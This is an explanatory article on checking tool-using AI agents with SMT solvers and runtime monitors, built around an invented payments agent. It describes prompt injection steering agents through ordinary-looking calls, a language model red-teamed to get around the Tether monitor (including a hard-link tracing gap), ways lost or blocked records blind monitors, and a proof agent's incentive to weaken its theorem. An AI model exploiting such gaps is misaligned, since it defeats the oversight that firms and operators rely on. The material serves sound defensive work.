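# Runtime Verification and SMT-Based Checking of AI Systems

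## What solvers and monitors check

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that uses logic to establish whether a system meets its requirements. Two of its tools, SMT solvers and runtime monitors, are now used to check AI systems. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true. A runtime monitor is a program that reads the record of a system's actions as it grows and reports whether the system has kept a rule, has broken it, or could still do either. Most current work with solvers and monitors concerns agents. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a tool-calling agent as a large language model with a list of tools, which the model invokes by generating a tool call. A tool may search a mailbox, delete a file or move money.

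A solver checks what a set of rules allows, while a monitor checks what happens in a particular run. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its bills under a set of rules. Before the agent runs, a solver can determine whether those rules could ever allow a payment of $10,000, considering every payee and amount at once. If the rules don't allow it, that result holds for every run in which they are actually in force. During a run, a monitor can use the agent's actions to check whether it has paid out too much in the current session. If it hasn't, that result may be out of date after the agent's next action.

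### A payments agent

An invented example makes this concrete. The agent works in the accounts office of a small firm, where it reads invoices and emails. It has four tools: `lookup_payee` fetches a payee's bank details, `request_approval` asks a manager to agree to a payment, `transfer` sends the money, and `send_receipt` confirms the payment to the payee. The firm has four requirements, a requirement being what people want the system to do or avoid, stated in ordinary language:

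- R1: No single transfer exceeds 2,500 dollars.
- R2: Every transfer follows an approval for the same payee and amount within the past hour.
- R3: Transfers requested in one session total at most 5,000 dollars.
- R4: A receipt follows every completed transfer before the session ends.

An event is one recorded step of a system, such as a tool call with its arguments, result and time. (Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, store each call as a tuple of four items: the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the position in the run.) A trace is the ordered record of the events of one run. Here is the payments agent on a busy afternoon, with the session still open at the end:

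| Event | Time | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 | `lookup_payee`: Harbor Printing | account found |
| 2 | 14:03 | `request_approval`: Harbor Printing, $2,400 | approved |
| 3 | 14:10 | `transfer`: Harbor Printing, $2,400 | completed |
| 4 | 14:11 | `send_receipt`: Harbor Printing, $2,400 | sent |
| 5 | 14:20 | `request_approval`: Delta Freight, $1,900 | approved |
| 6 | 14:25 | `transfer`: Delta Freight, $1,900 | completed |
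| 7 | 14:30 | `request_approval`: Mill Supplies, $1,200 | approved |
| 8 | 14:31 | `transfer`: Mill Supplies, $1,200 | completed |

A specification is a requirement written as a formula that a program can check. A rule set, or policy, is the set of permissions and prohibitions that a deployed system enforces. R1 is what the firm wants, but the rule set its payment server applies may differ from it, for example because somebody hastily added an exception.

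A trace holds only what its designers chose to record. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), it consists of user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, and the monitors neither observe nor constrain the model's internal reasoning. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes a specification that mentions only reading and sending emails. An agent that reads an email, leaks a password and sends a proper reply passes the check, because the specification has no term for the leak. The afternoon's trace has a similar gap. No `lookup_payee` call precedes the payment to Delta Freight, so the agent may have copied the account number from an email, which none of R1 to R4 forbids.

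### Every case at once

Suppose the firm's payment server allows a transfer if the amount is at most 2,500 dollars or if the payee is on a list of standing suppliers. To test this rule set against R1, an engineer asks the solver for trouble, namely an amount and a payee for which the server allows the transfer although the amount is over the limit:

(amount ≤ 2500 or standing(payee)) and amount > 2500

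The solver answers "satisfiable", meaning that some assignment of values makes the formula true, and it can supply one: 2,501 dollars to a standing supplier, say. Such an assignment is a counterexample, a concrete case in which the property fails. Once the firm strikes out the exception for standing suppliers, the formula shrinks to "amount ≤ 2500 and amount > 2500", and the answer changes to "unsatisfiable". No assignment works, so this rule set allows no transfer above the limit to anybody. (Newcomers tend to trip here. "Unsatisfiable" is the good news, because the question asked for a violation.)

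The same inversion works for any property if the solver's language can express both the property and its negation. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026), which defines the common input language of these solvers, states that a formula is valid in a theory exactly when its negation is not satisfiable in that theory. The solver can cover infinitely many amounts because it splits the formula into true-or-false cases and passes the arithmetic in each case to a specialised procedure, instead of trying amounts one by one.

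The solver's third possible answer is "unknown". Barrett and colleagues define this as an inconclusive search, either because the solver hit a resource limit or because its method is incomplete. It is not evidence for or against R1, so recording it as "no violation found" is a mistake.

When a solver answers "unsatisfiable", it can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the asserted conditions that cannot all be true together. If the server's rule set has forty conditions and the core contains only the 2,500-dollar cap and the engineer's question, the proof does not depend on the other thirty-nine. When the contradiction is unwanted, as when two rules together block every payment, the engineer can use the core to find the conflicting rules.

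The "theories" in the solver's name determine whether symbols stand for whole numbers, real numbers, strings, arrays or machine integers of a set width, and the choice can change the answer. De Moura and Bjørner (2011), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, discuss a routine that searches a sorted array by computing the midpoint between two positions. In ordinary arithmetic, the sum of two positive positions is always positive. In 32-bit machine arithmetic, 2³⁰ plus 2³⁰ gives −2³¹, so the midpoint becomes negative and the program reads outside its array. An analysis that uses the theory of bit-vectors catches this bug because it models fixed-width numbers as the machine handles them. If the analysis assumes ordinary whole numbers, it misses the bug because the sum never overflows. The amount field on a payment server could overflow in the same way.

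### Formulas about time

R1 applies to one transfer at a time. R2 and R4 are about the order of events, which is convenient to express in temporal logic. This logic adds operators such as the four below. Each operator yields true or false at a given event in a trace.

| Operator | True at an event when | On the afternoon's trace |
|---|---|---|
| always p | p holds at this event and at every later one | "Always, no transfer above $2,500" is true at event 1 if the run stops after event 8 |
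| eventually p | p holds at this event or at some later one | "Eventually a receipt to Harbor Printing" is true at event 3, thanks to event 4 |
| once p | p held at this event or at some earlier one | "Once an approval for Delta Freight" is false up to event 4 and true from event 5 on |
| p since q | q held at this event or an earlier one, and p has held at every event after that | "No receipt to Delta Freight since a transfer to Delta Freight" is true from event 6 on |

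The last row expresses R4 as a check that looks back from the end of the session. If "no receipt since a transfer" is true for a payee, a receipt is still outstanding, and this must not be the case for any payee when the session closes.

In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) wrote "always" as G and "eventually" as F. He counted the present as part of the future, as in the table. His formula G(p → Fq) means that whenever p is true, q is true then or later. If p is a completed transfer and q is a matching receipt, the formula is R4 without its deadline.

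Pnueli worked with the future operators alone and left the past ones out, because he found the future ones adequate for his purpose. Checks on agents lean the other way. A program that must decide now whether to let a transfer through has only the past to go on. One of the generic rules that Kekatos and colleagues use looks like this:

always, for every a: destructive(a) → once approved(a)

In words, any irreversible action needs an earlier approval. R2 has the same form, but it also needs variables for the payee and the amount, so that an approval for Harbor Printing does not cover a payment to Delta Freight, and a clock, so that yesterday's approval does not count. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) provides both, with variables that range over data such as payees, and time windows. Pnueli had seen the need for a clock, but he wrote that whether a system responds within milliseconds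 or within ten seconds was a separate domain of questions, and he did not take it up.

### One run at a time

A monitor gives a verdict on each specification. After event 8 of the afternoon's trace, R1 and R2 have not been broken, because the largest transfer is 2,400 dollars and no approval was more than seven minutes old when the agent used it. R3 is broken, because event 8 takes the session's total from 4,300 to 5,500 dollars. R4 is undecided, because the agent may still send the missing receipts for Delta Freight and Mill Supplies.

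A monitor can check a trace after the fact, or it can run at an enforcement point, a place outside the AI system that holds a proposed action until the monitor returns a verdict. Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, runs at an enforcement point. It appends the proposed call to the trace so far and checks whether the longer trace would still comply with the specification. In one of their examples, the specification requires an earlier call to an authentication tool. The trace contains none, so Agent-C classifies the proposed call as non-compliant.

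A solver's or monitor's verdict is only about the formula it was given. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs through an existing monitor, MonPoly. In one run, the agent searched a database, read a record, called a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deleted the record. MonPoly raised no alarm because an approval came before the deletion. In another run, the monitor's log contained a single data export and no approval, and MonPoly raised an alarm. Both runs came from STAC, a collection made up entirely of attacks, so the first run was also an attack even though it satisfied the rule.

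Nothing the agent does later can fix the broken R3, which is not true of R4. R1, R2 and R3 are safety properties, which require that something never happen. Every violation of a safety property is visible after finitely many events. A liveness property requires that something eventually happen, and no finite trace can refute it. For example, "A receipt eventually follows every transfer" is a liveness property if there is no deadline, because the agent could always send the receipt later.

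Because R4 ends with "before the session ends", a monitor can detect a missing receipt at that point if the trace records the end of the session as an event. Strictly speaking, this makes R4 a safety property as well, but the violation shows only long after the money has gone. Elkoussy and Perez run into this problem with rules such as "every search call must lead to a later cite call". No part of an unfinished run can show that such a rule has been broken, so they leave it out of the live check and apply it to the completed trace.

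### Where the methods came from

These techniques have separate histories. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written with a panel for the US Air Force, described the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. It had to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely, which ruled out an operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. In 1977 Pnueli adapted a logic of tenses to programs, partly because correctness usually meant giving the right output at the end, and operating systems are not supposed to end. Specialised uses of SMT solvers, for instance inside theorem provers, go back to the late 1970s, according to de Moura and Bjørner. The SMT-LIB initiative set out in 2003 to give the solvers common languages and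 a shared library of test problems, which now holds more than 400,000. Runtime verification took its name from a workshop in 2001. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roșu, at NASA's Ames Research Center, were among its pioneers, with a tool that checked Java programs against temporal formulas by analysing single executions.

### Why agents revived the interest

Agents that call tools can break a rule through a series of calls that are each acceptable, as the afternoon's trace shows. While R1 holds, no transfer exceeds 2,500 dollars, and two transfers at that limit total exactly 5,000, which R3 allows. Breaking R3 therefore takes at least three transfers, each of which passes a check on single transfers. Similarly, Barke and Murali describe a shopping agent whose purchases are each acceptable but together exceed the user's budget. Other dangers depend on facts that the call itself doesn't show. Kekatos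 and colleagues point out that a transfer can be dangerous because of where its payee came from, and that operating a physical device can be dangerous because of how recently it was last operated.

Attackers can exploit this by planting an instruction in an invoice or web page that the agent reads. The instruction can steer the agent through a series of ordinary-looking calls. STAC contains 483 recorded attacks of this kind and reports success rates above 90 percent.

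A counter on the payment server and a few lines of code are enough to check R3, and for R3 alone they are probably a better choice than a formal logic. Kekatos and colleagues concede that, with enough custom code, a rule that keeps state can encode a check over a finite history. They object that each application then encodes its policies afresh, in code that is hard to audit, reuse or verify. The case for a common logic grows stronger as the number of requirements increases and more systems must share them.

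The other reason is that the agent has no fixed program that could be proved never to overpay. Barke and Murali describe its "program" as spread across prompts, tools, memories and workflows, and the agent may rewrite some of these while it runs. The survey *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) treats proofs about whole pipelines that contain a large language model as impractical for now, and recommends runtime verification for them as a complement to static proof.

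Some parts of the system do have a fixed text, and their properties can still be proved. Barke and Murali give the example of a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Before deployment, an analysis of the workflow can check whether any path reaches the refund tool before the returned item has arrived. During a run, a monitor keeps track of the facts established so far. If the agent proposes a refund of 127 dollars on an order whose return status is "not shipped", the monitor blocks the call and the agent has to plan again. Barke and Murali also suggest SMT-style checks during the run, such as whether the money already spent plus the next purchase still fits the budget.

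## Turning written requirements into formulas

Solvers and monitors check formulas, so someone first has to translate the firm's four English requirements into formulas. It helps to start by asking what an engineer would have to examine to tell whether each requirement holds, because the answer determines which logic the engineer needs and what the trace must contain.

R1 can be checked from the current call alone, by comparing the amount argument of `transfer` with 2,500. R2 and R3 depend on earlier events and the data in them, such as which payee the manager approved and how much the agent has already sent. R2 also depends on elapsed time, so each event needs a timestamp. R4 depends on the receipt, an event that occurs only after the agent sends the money.

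Requirements about the meaning of free text are harder. If the firm adds "No receipt may promise further business", no comparison of payees, amounts or times can decide whether a message complies. A formula can only pass the message to a classifier and compare the score with a threshold. AWS's guide to its rule-translation tool, *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, gives the example of a bank that wants to reject any dispute filing whose description contains a Social Security number. The translated rule runs a detector on the description and refuses the filing if the detector's confidence is at least 0.2, a default the tool used because the bank's sentence gave no threshold. The comparison with 0.2 is exact, but whether the rule catches a number spelled out in words depends on the detector.

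AWS gives four reasons why some requirements can't be translated. "Act in the customer's best financial interest" specifies no action or condition. "Redact the number before storing the note" requires changing the data, whereas a rule can only allow or refuse a call. A ban on wire transfers at weekends and on bank holidays is precise, but AWS's rule language, Dogwood, has no calendar. A daily cap across all of a customer's simultaneous sessions can't be translated because the checker examines one session at a time. The tool sets such sentences aside before it translates anything, because it might otherwise produce a rule that passes every syntax check but enforces something other than the requirement.

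### Recurring shapes

Most requirements about order and time fit one of a few templates. In the table, p, q and r stand for kinds of event.

| Template | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | p never happens | always (not p) |
| Precedence | p happens only after q | always (p → once q) |
| Response | q follows every p | always (p → eventually q) |
| Bounded response | q follows every p within time d | always (p → eventually within d, q) |
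| Forbidden until | after r, no p until q | always (p → not ((not q) since r)) |

In the last formula, "(not q) since r" is true from the moment r happens until q happens, and the formula rules out p during that time. If `lookup_payee` returns a new account number for a supplier, for example, the firm could use this formula to block transfers to that supplier until a manager approves one.

With p now standing for a payee and a for an amount, the firm's requirements look like this:

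R1: always, for every p and a: transfer(p, a) → a ≤ 2500

R2: always, for every p and a: transfer(p, a) → once within 1 hour, approved(p, a)

R3: always: the sum of a over all transfer(p, a) so far in the session ≤ 5000

R4: always, for every p and a: session_end → not (no receipt(p, a) since completed(p, a))

Here transfer(p, a) is the agent's request to send the money, and completed(p, a) is the result returned when the transfer succeeds. R1 is an absence rule, since it amounts to "no transfer above 2,500 dollars". R2 is precedence with a time window. R4 is a response rule whose deadline is an event. R3 fits no template because it adds up amounts, which requires an extension of the logic that can compute sums. The sum has to run over transfers rather than distinct amounts, because otherwise two payments of 1,200 dollars would count once.

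R3 must also specify whether its total counts attempted or completed transfers. Suppose a monitor refuses event 8, the 1,200-dollar transfer to Mill Supplies, and the agent then proposes sending 600 dollars to someone else. The firm has sent 4,300 dollars, so the new transfer would fit under the cap. But if the refused request still counts, the total is already 5,500 dollars and the agent can send nothing more in this session. If only completed transfers count, the agent can start two at once and the total will include neither while they are pending. AWS recommends stating which is meant, and suggests that caps usually apply to attempts and prerequisites to outcomes.

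Even then, an author should test what the system records. AWS's guide counts a denied call as an attempt, and its example rules count attempts by matching "request" events. But *Authoring temporal policies*, AWS's reference documentation for the same language, says a request event is recorded for each *authorised* request, and it classifies a denied call as "error". On that description, a denied transfer would not count towards R3.

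Other gaps are easier to spot when someone writes the formula. "Recently" cannot be translated until someone picks a number of minutes. "No more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by one caller or three to one account. "At least three" and "more than three" differ by one action. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* adds the example "allow when A or B and C", which is ambiguous without brackets.

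### An approval that works twice

R2 has a flaw that none of these questions brings out. Consider a short session:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:03 | The manager approves 2,400 dollars for Harbor Printing |
| 14:10 | The agent transfers 2,400 dollars to Harbor Printing |
| 14:10 | The agent transfers 2,400 dollars to Harbor Printing again |
| 14:11 | The agent sends Harbor Printing a receipt for 2,400 dollars |
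| 14:12 | The session ends |

Neither transfer exceeds 2,500 dollars. Each comes within an hour after an approval for the same payee and amount. The total is 4,800 dollars, and a receipt follows both transfers. All four formulas are true, but the firm has paid the same bill twice. The formula for R2 matches its sentence, so the translation isn't at fault. The manager meant to approve one payment, but the sentence omits that.

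The repair is to make each approval good for one transfer:

R2, repaired: always, for every p and a: transfer(p, a) → (no completed(p, a)) since within 1 hour, approved(p, a)

In words, the agent may send the money if the manager approved it within the past hour and no matching transfer has been completed since. AWS documents the same pattern as a "one-time-use approval", though in its example any completed transfer uses up the approval, whatever the payee or amount. The rule has to refer to completed transfers because the event being checked is itself a request. If the rule required that no transfer had been *requested* since the approval, it would be false at every transfer and would block them all.

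This version still has a gap. As InfoQ (2026) points out in a report on Dogwood, agents issue tool calls in parallel, and a rule that is correct for calls in sequence can fail when they overlap. If the agent sends both transfers before either has completed, both pass. The firm can close the gap by letting the request use up the approval:

R2, stricter: always, for every p and a: transfer(p, a) → (once within 1 hour, approved(p, a)) and previously (no transfer(p, a) since approved(p, a))

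"Previously" evaluates what follows it at the event before the current one, so the transfer under judgement doesn't count against itself. This works only if the monitor processes the two requests one after the other. The drawback is that a transfer that fails because of a bank outage also uses up its approval, and the manager has to approve it again. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) deliberately made the same choice in *NOMOS*, a compiler that turns written policies into rules for tool calls. They argue that an agent that retries on its own can drift far from the call the user approved.

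Both repairs fail when Harbor Printing sends two genuine invoices for 2,400 dollars and the manager approves both at once, because the first transfer then uses up both approvals. The solution is to give every approval an identifier, require `transfer` to include it, and forbid a second transfer with the same identifier. Receipts also need identifiers that can't be reused, since one receipt satisfied R4 for two payments. These changes affect the tools as well as the formulas.

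### Rules that block everything and rules that never apply

Suppose the firm adds two more rules. A transfer must come no more than five minutes after its approval, so that the details are fresh. The agent must also wait ten minutes after an approval, so that the manager can change their mind. Each rule is sensible alone, but together they forbid every transfer. The two formulas are still consistent, because an agent that never makes a transfer satisfies both. An engineer who asks a solver whether all the rules can hold together will therefore get "satisfiable". To find the conflict, the engineer can ask whether the rules can all hold in a run that contains a transfer.

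Systems handle conflicting rules differently. In Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access rules, a prohibition always overrides a permission, so a conflict shows up only as refusals. AWS also has a separate service that checks statements against a set of rules. According to AWS, this service returns "impossible" for every request when its rules conflict, which makes the conflict hard to miss.

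A single rule can also block the step that would satisfy it. Yu and colleagues had a language model extract rules from a simulated shop's policy, which included the clause "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation". One resulting rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no customer could ever get help. The compiler repairs such a rule by exempting the tools that satisfy it. But it checks rules one at a time, so it misses pairs in which each rule blocks the tool that would satisfy the other.

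The opposite fault is harder to notice. A formula of the form p → q is true whenever p is false, so a rule whose condition never arises holds on every trace. If an engineer writes R2 for a tool named `wire_transfer` and the agent's tool is `transfer`, the monitor will never raise an alarm, and the record will look like perfect compliance. Yu and colleagues found such a fault in rules for a simulated office chat, where a prohibition never fired because it read an argument that the tool didn't have. When they substituted a broader condition that did fire, successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 57.1 to 14.3 percent.

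Mathematical proof has the same problem. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) recount a test in which researchers gave a translation program a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The program declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the translated claim is vacuously true and can be proved.

### Translation by language models

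Policies run to many pages, and companies would like a language model to translate them into formulas. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, describe trying this with a 1,242-word airline policy. They needed four attempts to turn it into SMT-LIB so that an SMT solver could check an agent's tool calls.

The first attempt, prompting a model to write the SMT-LIB directly, produced syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules. The second fed the solver's error messages back to the model and produced 50 to 60 lines of valid code, but left out many essential rules. The third used an automated reasoning tool from AWS and produced about 600 lines. These covered around 95 percent of the policy, according to a language model acting as judge, but still let the agent break it. The fourth added custom prompting instructions,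 a manual review of the code, and a benchmark to find rules that were too loose.

The looseness in the third version comes from a habit of English. The encoding of the cancellation policy contained, in effect:

booked within 24 hours → cancellation allowed

A person who reads "you may cancel within 24 hours" understands that later cancellations need some other ground. A formula that uses only "if" requires nothing when the booking is older, so the solver can set "cancellation allowed" to true for a booking made last month, and the call goes through. The encoding needs "if and only if", with every permitted ground listed on the left. Cedar avoids this problem because, as AWS explains, it denies any request that no rule permits.

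Later systems try to limit the model's errors. Yu and colleagues use a fixed vocabulary, letting the model choose only from existing tools and a prepared list of conditions. They run the extraction five times and keep the results that appear in a majority of runs. Filling in fixed patterns is an older idea than language models. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) lists translators from 2009 onwards that first match a sentence to a known pattern and then fill in its arguments. Another approach is type checking, in which a compiler rejects any rule that mentions a tool or field missing from the agent's tool list. AWS's Dogwood tool splits a document into single rules, translates each one, and returns compiler errors to the model for a limited number of retries.

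*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) adds a review of each condition. A model proposes one condition at a time, and a solver rejects any that allows no request or every request. A reviewer (a person or another model) then sees the condition in plain English beside its source sentence and approves or rejects it. If the document doesn't state whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the system asks the reviewer, which directly addresses the 24-hour problem. The vocabulary needs review too. In the paper's example, a musician lets band members download her album. If the vocabulary records only that a user has the role "band member", members of any band can download it, and no later check can detect the error.

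These precautions help. Vatsa and colleagues got an equivalent rule set in 89.0 percent of 200 cases with a known correct answer, compared with 66.0 percent when the same model wrote the rules directly. Their cases are about access to data, so they are closer to R1 than to R2 or R3. For a rate limit, their check confirms only that the rule refers to a counter and a threshold.

Translating requirements into temporal formulas looks harder. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports on a system that translates English into temporal logic, and Tolmach and Klaus cite two results from neighbouring fields. In all three cases, the output is well formed much more often than it is correct.

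| Task | Well formed | Right |
|---|---|---|
| English to temporal logic (*NeuroNL2LTL*) | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Graduate-level mathematics to the proof language Lean (cited by Tolmach and Klaus) | 89.5% | 60.5% |
| Existing software to models in the language TLA+ (cited by Tolmach and Klaus) | near 100% | about 46% |

In the first row, 86.2 percent of the outputs also passed checks that the formula was satisfiable and not trivial, so at least 58 percent of the outputs passed every automatic check and were still wrong. The general-purpose models in that comparison date from 2024 and did worse, with 15.4 percent at best. Current models would presumably do better. Part of the difficulty is connecting words to a particular system. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) found that translators were nearly perfect on older benchmarks, which tested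 only the logic, but performed poorly when they had to tie each term to a concrete environment. For R2, a translator must map "approval" to a `request_approval` call that came back "approved", not just to the call.

AWS's figures don't show how well its tools translate. The Dogwood guide gives no accuracy rate. For the older service that checks statements, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* quotes "up to 99% verification accuracy", but only "on unambiguous translations", which leaves out the cases where translation goes wrong.

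Yu and colleagues had to repair or reject 37 percent of the candidate rules extracted for an airline and 13 percent of those for a shop, because the rules named real tools but could not work. These faults were found by checking the rules' structure, which does not catch a well-formed rule that reverses the policy's meaning. On a telephone company's policy, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this error by replaying the rules over recorded runs of an agent that had worked without them. In the runs that had ended well, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

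### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Language models have made formal proofs easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, argue that the bottleneck is now the specification and the model of the system. A checked proof establishes that a theorem follows from its definitions. If a language model wrote the definitions, the theorem and the proof, and nobody reviewed the definitions or the theorem, the proof may have little to do with the program. Tolmach and Klaus add that an agent rewarded for finishing the proof has an incentive to weaken the theorem.

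The usual defence of formalising requirements is that it is useful even before anyone proves anything, because it exposes problems that are hard to see in prose. Tolmach and Klaus largely accept this. They cite Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, who had a model formalise a software kit and got 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions from a couple of short prompts.

Both positions fit the payments agent, but for different requirements. Formalising R3 exposed an ambiguity, because the formula must specify a kind of event and the sentence has only the word "transfers" and a participle. Formalising R2 exposed no problems. Every term had an obvious translation, and the flaw became apparent only in a session where the formula was true and the firm lost 2,400 dollars. Formalising a sentence exposes the choices it leaves open, but a requirement missing from the sentence will also be missing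 from the formula.

This is a reason to show concrete cases to the people who own the rules. AWS's statement-checking service has generated test questions and answers from the source document since November 2025, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes Greenlight, a newer AWS service that drafts rules for agents. Before a team accepts a proposed rule, Greenlight shows which scenarios and recorded calls the rule would block. A list of blocked calls helps find rules that are too strict, such as the backwards one about overdue bills. The list would not include the second payment to Harbor Printing, because R2 allows that payment. To find it, the manager would have to look through examples of calls the rules allow.

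## Recording evidence that a check can rely on

The formula for R2 refers to transfers and approvals, but an agent produces only text, including tool calls, and the tools return more text. A program has to turn this text into events before a monitor can evaluate any formula. If that program drops or mislabels a step, the monitor can return a wrong verdict even when the formula is correct.

### From tool calls to events

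The simplest recorder sits between the model and its tools. It intercepts each call, records the tool's name and arguments as one event, passes the call on, and records the result as a second event when the tool returns. The two events let a formula distinguish a requested transfer from a completed one.

Differently worded calls can have the same effect. Suppose the firm later adds two more tools that send money, `wire_transfer` and `pay_invoice`. The recorder should map all three tools to one event type, transfer(p, a). Otherwise R1 needs a clause for each tool and doesn't cover any tool whose clause somebody forgets to add. The recorder should also convert arguments to a common form, since one tool may take dollars and another cents. An account number is a better key for a payee than a name, because "Harbor Printing" and "Harbor Printing Ltd" may be the same payee.

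Mistakes in this mapping are easy to make and hard to notice. Kekatos and colleagues assigned event types by looking for verbs in tool names. One of their patterns for approvals, "ack", also matched unrelated tools for the chat program Slack. An error like this can disable R2, because that rule is satisfied wherever the monitor finds a matching approval. They corrected the error, and their patterns agreed with hand-assigned labels on 47 of 54 tool names. When they applied four different mappings to the same runs and formulas, the share of harmless runs that raised an alarm ranged from 26.0 to 43.9 percent. A firm with only a few tools should write the mapping by hand.

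Recorders also tend to keep too little. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft internet standard for agent identity lists seven minimum fields for an audit record, including the action requested but not arguments such as the recipient. From that record, a monitor could establish only that some transfer followed some approval, which is much weaker than R2. Timestamps alone also don't establish the order of events. The two duplicate payments to Harbor Printing in the previous section both happened at 14:10, so a sequence number is needed to order them.

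### When events are missing

Removing a single row from the afternoon's trace is enough to change a verdict:

| Missing event | Effect on the verdicts |
|---|---|
| 4: receipt to Harbor Printing | R4 will look broken for this payee when the session ends, although the agent sent the receipt |
| 5: approval for Delta Freight | R2 looks broken, although the manager approved the payment |
| 6: transfer to Delta Freight | R3 looks intact, because the total drops from 5,500 to 3,600 dollars |

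*Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns that a monitor can miss violations or report false ones if it treats a lossy record as complete.

A verdict that depends on something *not* having happened is sound only if the record is complete. "R3 is intact" requires that there were no further transfers, and "R2 is broken" requires that there was no approval. But if the recorded transfers total 5,500 dollars, R3 is broken regardless of which events are missing from the record.

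Records go missing even without an attacker. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 9.66 percent of records were silently lost when two processes wrote to the same log at the same time, and 31.32 percent when eight did.

When the evidence comes from several machines, a better monitor can't fully solve the problem. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, prove this with an argument that carries over to R3. Suppose the firm has two payment servers that report to one monitor, and the first reports transfers of 4,300 dollars. In one scenario, the second server transfers 1,200 dollars and an attacker blocks its report. In the other, the second server transfers nothing. The monitor has received the same events in both scenarios, so it must give the same answer. "Broken" is wrong in the second scenario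 and "intact" is wrong in the first. A monitor that has to answer by a deadline therefore needs a third answer, "unknown". (The proof assumes that a report can take arbitrarily long. If every report arrives within a known time, silence after that time is informative.)

Sequence numbers let the monitor return "unknown" less often. If each server numbers its events and the monitor receives numbers 7 and 9, then number 8 is missing. Losing the most recent event leaves no such gap, so each server also sends a periodic report with the highest number it has used. If that report doesn't arrive before a timeout, the monitor marks the server's record as unavailable. One report per server per period is enough, however many events there are. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues tested this on a robot swarm with missions planned by a language model. Under injected faults, a simpler monitor gave three false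 all-clears and theirs gave none. The scheme assumes that the servers report their own activity honestly.

A check can sometimes reach a definite verdict even when the record has a gap. In *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information*, Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) replace the gap with the set of all event sequences that could have filled it, and carry that set through the calculation. Suppose one event is missing and the payment server enforces R1, so the event added at most 2,500 dollars to the total. If the recorded total is 2,000 dollars, R3 holds whatever the event was. If the recorded total is 3,600 dollars, the true total is between 3,600 and 6,100 dollars, so the verdict must be "unknown".

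### At the tool gateway or in the operating system

Sequence numbers reveal missing records only on channels that carry the numbers. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed recording architecture, puts recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation. An action taken by any other route leaves no gap in the numbering. Similarly, AWS says its enforcement covers all tool traffic that goes through its gateway, the server that relays an agent's calls.

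For the payments agent, a gateway is a good place to record, because every transfer passes through it as a call with a payee and an amount. A gateway works badly for an agent that can run shell commands, because a call such as `python report.py` doesn't show which files the script reads or where it sends them. To find out, a recorder has to capture system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. *AgentSight* (2025) does this with eBPF, a facility for running small, checked programs inside the operating system's kernel. It also captures the agent's encrypted traffic, so that an engineer can connect what the agent intended with what it did.

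*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) goes further by holding back a command's effects until a check has passed. It runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the file system, while a proxy holds the command's network requests. Tether reconstructs from the system calls which process started which, what files each one read and wrote, and where it tried to send data. It condenses all this into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload. If the rules allow every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

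In Tether's running example, an agent may read a company's inventory but must not send it out. The agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies the inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether keeps a sensitivity label for every file. It allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the copy gave the report the inventory's label. The label follows the data through any number of intermediate files. A rule written over past calls has no labels, so its author has to write out the chain of copies, up to some fixed length.

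System calls don't show what a program does with data internally. If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes `b.txt`, Tether treats `b.txt` as containing data from `a.txt`. This cautious assumption causes false alarms. For example, searching the whole disk with `grep -r` opens the secret files, and Tether then blocks later actions as though the agent had read them.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean 4, a programming language with a small kernel that checks proofs. They proved, among other things, that adding a permissive rule can't override a refusal by an existing one, and that a refused action doesn't change any labels. The proofs don't cover whether Tether derives the right actions from the system calls, so the team tested that by generating random chains of file operations and by telling a language model to get around the monitor. The model succeeded in 40 percent of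 its attempts at first and in none after three rounds of repairs. One fault was that the tracing missed hard links, which are second names for the same file.

They then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. For comparison, they used Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code that uses a language model to judge each command.

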